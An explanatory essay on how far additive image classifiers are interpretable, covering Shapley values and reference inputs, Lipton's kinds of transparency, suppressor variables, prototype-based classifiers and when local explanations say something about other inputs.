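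Additivity makes some questions much easier to answer. Suppose someone wants to know how few tiles they could blank out to make "dog" lose to "cat". With an additive classifier, they can blank out tiles in order of how much each contributes to the lead of "dog", stopping when "cat" wins. If the tiles interact, they may have to try combinations, and 49 tiles have about 563 trillion of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions take less computation to answer. By this definition, linear models are provably more interpretable than neural networks, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check).

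### Shapley values and the reference input

The Shapley value, which averages a region's effect over all orders of adding regions, can also be used when regions interact. To compute it, one needs a reference image r that supplies the content of the regions not yet added. Let v(J) be the score of an image that takes the regions in the set J from the photograph x and the rest from r. With d regions, the Shapley value of region j is

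Φⱼ = Σ_J [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] · [v(J with j) − v(J)]

where J runs over all sets of regions without j. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in J come before j.

If the score is a constant plus one term fⱼ(xⱼ) per region, adding region j replaces fⱼ(rⱼ) with fⱼ(xⱼ) and changes nothing else. The second bracket is therefore the same for every J. The shares add up to 1, so

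Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(rⱼ)

In an additive model, then, a region's Shapley value is its own term minus the reference's term. But in the earlier network that scores 1 for "dog" only if an ear and a muzzle are both visible, the ear adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5, although it doesn't add 0.5 in either order.

The choice of reference matters because "no evidence" need not correspond to a score of zero. Suppose a network for retinal photographs gives healthy tissue a local "disease" score of −2. Its training data contained no black tiles, and it happens to give them a score of 1. The table shows the contributions of four tiles relative to three references.

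| Tile | Local score | Relative to a score of zero | Relative to healthy tissue | Relative to a black tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lesion | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Faint lesion | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Healthy | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Healthy | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Sum | | 0.25 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The faint lesion counts against disease in the first and third comparisons and for it in the second. All three columns are correct, and each sums to the class score of 0.25 minus the score of its reference. A doctor would probably want the comparison with healthy tissue, but an ordinary evidence map shows the comparison with zero. The tiles rank in the same order in all three columns only because each reference looks the same everywhere. If the reference were another patient's photograph, the order could change too.

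The zero point of the local scores is also partly arbitrary. If every local score rose by 2 and the model subtracted 2 at the end, no class score would change, but the faint lesion's raw term would become positive. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several ways in which the terms of such models are not uniquely determined, and they urge caution in calling the models interpretable. Subtracting a reference removes the ambiguity about the zero point, because the added 2 cancels.

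### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the general claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton distinguishes three properties that people mean when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability means that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. This is easy for the rent model. The linear head of a ResNet-50 needs 2,048 multiplications for one class, which would take almost three hours at five seconds each, not counting the calculations in the convolutional layers. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

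Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Lipton points out that linear models often need such inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work on nearly raw data. A GAP classifier's head is an extreme case, since its inputs are the output of dozens of layers. Grouping the sum by region helps, because people can look at a patch of a photograph in a way they can't look at channel 1,307. But each regional term is still a sum over 2,048 channels.

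Even when the inputs have clear names, a weight can be hard to interpret on its own. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. This could apply to a linear head trained on fixed features, but the CNN that produces the features has no such guarantee.

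Lipton concludes that a claim of interpretability is meaningful only with a definition. When Draelos and Carin call regression fully interpretable, they mean that one can split a prediction into its terms. One can also do this with the tile classifier, but it is not simulatable, nor is it decomposable inside a tile.

### Large weights on inputs that carry no signal

A harder objection applies even to a linear model with two inputs. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) consider a brain recording with two channels. One picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second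 channel contains no signal.

Here is a version in which signal and noise are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability:

| Signal | Noise | Input 1 (signal + noise) | Input 2 (noise) | Term of input 1 | Term of input 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

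The score always equals the signal, but in the second row the whole score of 1 comes from the input that contains only noise. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

Removal tests do not identify the suppressor. Without input 2, the score in the two middle rows is 0, so the model's predictions there are guesses and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for a version with continuous noise, in which both deleting the suppressor and shuffling its values make it look important.

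Shapley values do not expose it either. With the average input (0, 0) as the reference, the second row gives input 1 a value of 0 and input 2 a value of 1. Another version of the Shapley value replaces missing inputs with what one would expect given the visible ones. That changes the values to 0.5 each, so the suppressor still gets credit. (It also shows that the equality between Shapley values and terms fails if the filling depends on the visible regions.)

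In a photograph, the lighting can act as the noise. Suppose a GAP classifier distinguishes a yellow finch from a paler one, and some of the photographs were taken in warm evening light. One channel measures how yellow the feathers look, which depends on the species and the light. Another measures how yellow a grey rock looks, which depends only on the light. Weights of 1 and −1 for the yellow species cancel the effect of the light. In an evening photograph, the rock then has a strongly negative value in the evidence map, and someone might conclude that the paler finch prefers rocks, even if both species sit on them equally often. Additivity does not prevent this mistake, even though the cells' terms are exact and independent of each other.

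Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, name lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in image classification. In *EXACT* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, smoothing the noise in artificial images is enough to create suppressors. The smoothing makes background pixels correlate with object pixels, so the background reveals some of the noise that covers the object.

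Haufe and Meinecke's group also simulated recordings on an 8×8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong disturbance in the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Over 100 simulated datasets, the correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. A sparse set of weights can therefore still include suppressors.

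Their remedy is to compute each input's covariance with the model's output. In the table, this is 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, which correctly identifies input 1 as the one that carries the signal. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to additive models, which have the same problem. However, the model still uses input 2 despite its covariance of 0. Raising input 2 by 1 while input 1 stays fixed lowers the score by 1.

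According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes too far if interpreting a model means knowing what it computes, because the weights 1 and −1 describe the calculation perfectly. But the examples do show that a large contribution from a region doesn't imply a relation between that region and the class, which is what people often want to infer. For instance, a large weight on an applicant's sex in a hiring model could mean that the model discriminates or that it is removing the influence of sex from another input, and we can tell which only by examining the data.

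### Where the evidence is and what it is

As with the angler's fingers in the tench photographs, an exact map can locate the evidence without revealing what the network responds to there.

Looking at individual channels rarely settles this. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) attribute much of the difficulty to channels that respond to several unrelated things. They designed a CNN that assigns a fixed group of channels to each class and averages each group over all positions, much as Lin and colleagues did in 2013 with one map per class. Each group's average map is then identical to the Grad-CAM map for its class. This design keeps classes from mixing in the last layer, but a map for "stork" still doesn't show which property of the stork mattered.

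The class weights themselves might describe what the network looks for. In their paper on self-explanation, Boubekki and Clemmensen use the averaging identity to recast a GAP classifier as a prototype model. Each class's weight vector serves as its prototype, and the class score is the average similarity between the prototype and the cells. They test how well these prototypes represent the data, using a ResNet-34 on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (STL10) and photographs of birds (CUB).

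The measure was the cosine similarity between a prototype and the pooled vectors of its class, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For comparison, they ran k-means, a clustering algorithm, on each class's pooled vectors and used the cluster centres as prototypes.

| | MNIST | STL10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to own class, class weights | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
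| Similarity to own class, k-means with one centre | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Test accuracy, linear layer | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Test accuracy, k-means with five centres per class | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Test accuracy, cells vote for the nearest centre | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |

The class weights represent the data poorly because they are trained to separate classes, which doesn't require them to resemble any class. In the noise example, too, the average input when the signal is 1 is (1, 0), but the best weights are (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

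Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore replace the linear layer. The new classifier assigns an image to the class of the centre nearest to its pooled vector, and loses at most half a point of accuracy. It also keeps more additivity than one might expect. If m is the pooled vector and p and q are two centres, the difference between the squared distances is

‖m − p‖² − ‖m − q‖² = −2m·(p − q) + ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

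The term ‖m‖², which would mix the cells, cancels when any two centres are compared. The remaining expression is linear in m, so the comparison still splits exactly into one term per cell.

In another version, each cell votes for the class of its nearest centre. Users see two maps. The first shows how important each cell is for the class, and the second groups similar cells and illustrates each group with training patches. Users can guess from these patches what the evidence is, but the map does not name the shared property. The experiments measure similarity and accuracy but do not test what people understand. Adding features from earlier layers gave more detailed maps but cut accuracy on CUB to 52.8%.

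### What one explanation reveals about other inputs

People usually want to learn something about other predictions from an explanation of one. A doctor who learns that a lesion raised the score by 2 will expect a similar lesion to matter in the next patient. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when such conclusions are safe.

One definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of all functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows about it. Learning the prediction for one input rules out every function that would have predicted something else. Learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, it further restricts what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs. After an uninformative explanation, every combination of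 predictions on other inputs that was possible before is still possible.

The gradient of a linear function is informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole function. But if the function may have tiny wiggles around a straight line, the gradient at one point could be almost anything, however small the wiggles are, so it is uninformative.

Additivity does not guarantee an informative explanation. For an additive model, the common version of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, accurately returns each term minus its average over the data. Günther and colleagues nevertheless prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose terms are decision trees of unlimited depth. In the rent model, if the curve for floor area can jump anywhere, learning that 60 square metres add 900 euros leaves the contribution of 61 square metres completely open. The result holds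 for any finite number of explanations. SHAP is informative for ordinary decision trees of limited depth, even though they need not be additive, so informativeness here depends on limiting the model's complexity.

These theorems concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. By the same reasoning, though, an evidence map gives information about a linear head if the feature vectors are known. The class score gives one equation for the head's weights, while a map of 49 cells gives up to 49 equations. These rule out many possible heads but can't determine all 2,048 weights.

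Additive image classifiers are closer to the deep trees when viewed as functions of the pixels. Each tile's term comes from a deep network, so its value for one tile doesn't limit its value for a slightly different tile unless the network's output is known to change slowly. The theorem doesn't settle whether a real network is stable, because a real network has a fixed size and cannot produce every function. But stability still needs separate evidence, and ResNet-50's predictions are sensitive to one-pixel shifts, which is a reason not to assume it.

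Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations reasonable for exploring data and finding bugs, but object to relying on them where people need guarantees. An explanation can become informative if it comes with further facts, such as a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

### The case for a limited but exact account

Defenders of additive models can grant these points and claim only that the sum exactly describes the step that combines the regional scores, not how each region is scored. Lipton accepts claims of this kind because a form of transparency "can be shown directly" if a model has it.

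People can also check such an account. If the tile classifier's map attributes 0.2 to a tile and 0.05 to its replacement, making the swap must lower the score by 0.15 in every photograph that contains the tile. A single exception would show that the account is wrong. A gradient heatmap of a network with interactions gives no comparable prediction for large changes.

A limited account can also be useful. Brendel and Bethge used one to find the patches behind BagNet-33's errors, and in retinal screening it mainly saved doctors time. Even Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, who hold that simple models share the faults of other explanation methods, accept that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate.

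Additivity also makes the remaining questions easier to investigate. To find out whether the network responds to the colour of the fingers or to their outline, a researcher can edit that one tile hundreds of times and run the network on the tile alone. The measured effects on the class score then apply to every photograph that contains the tile. With a ResNet-50, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment in each photograph, because the rest of the picture can change a cell's response.
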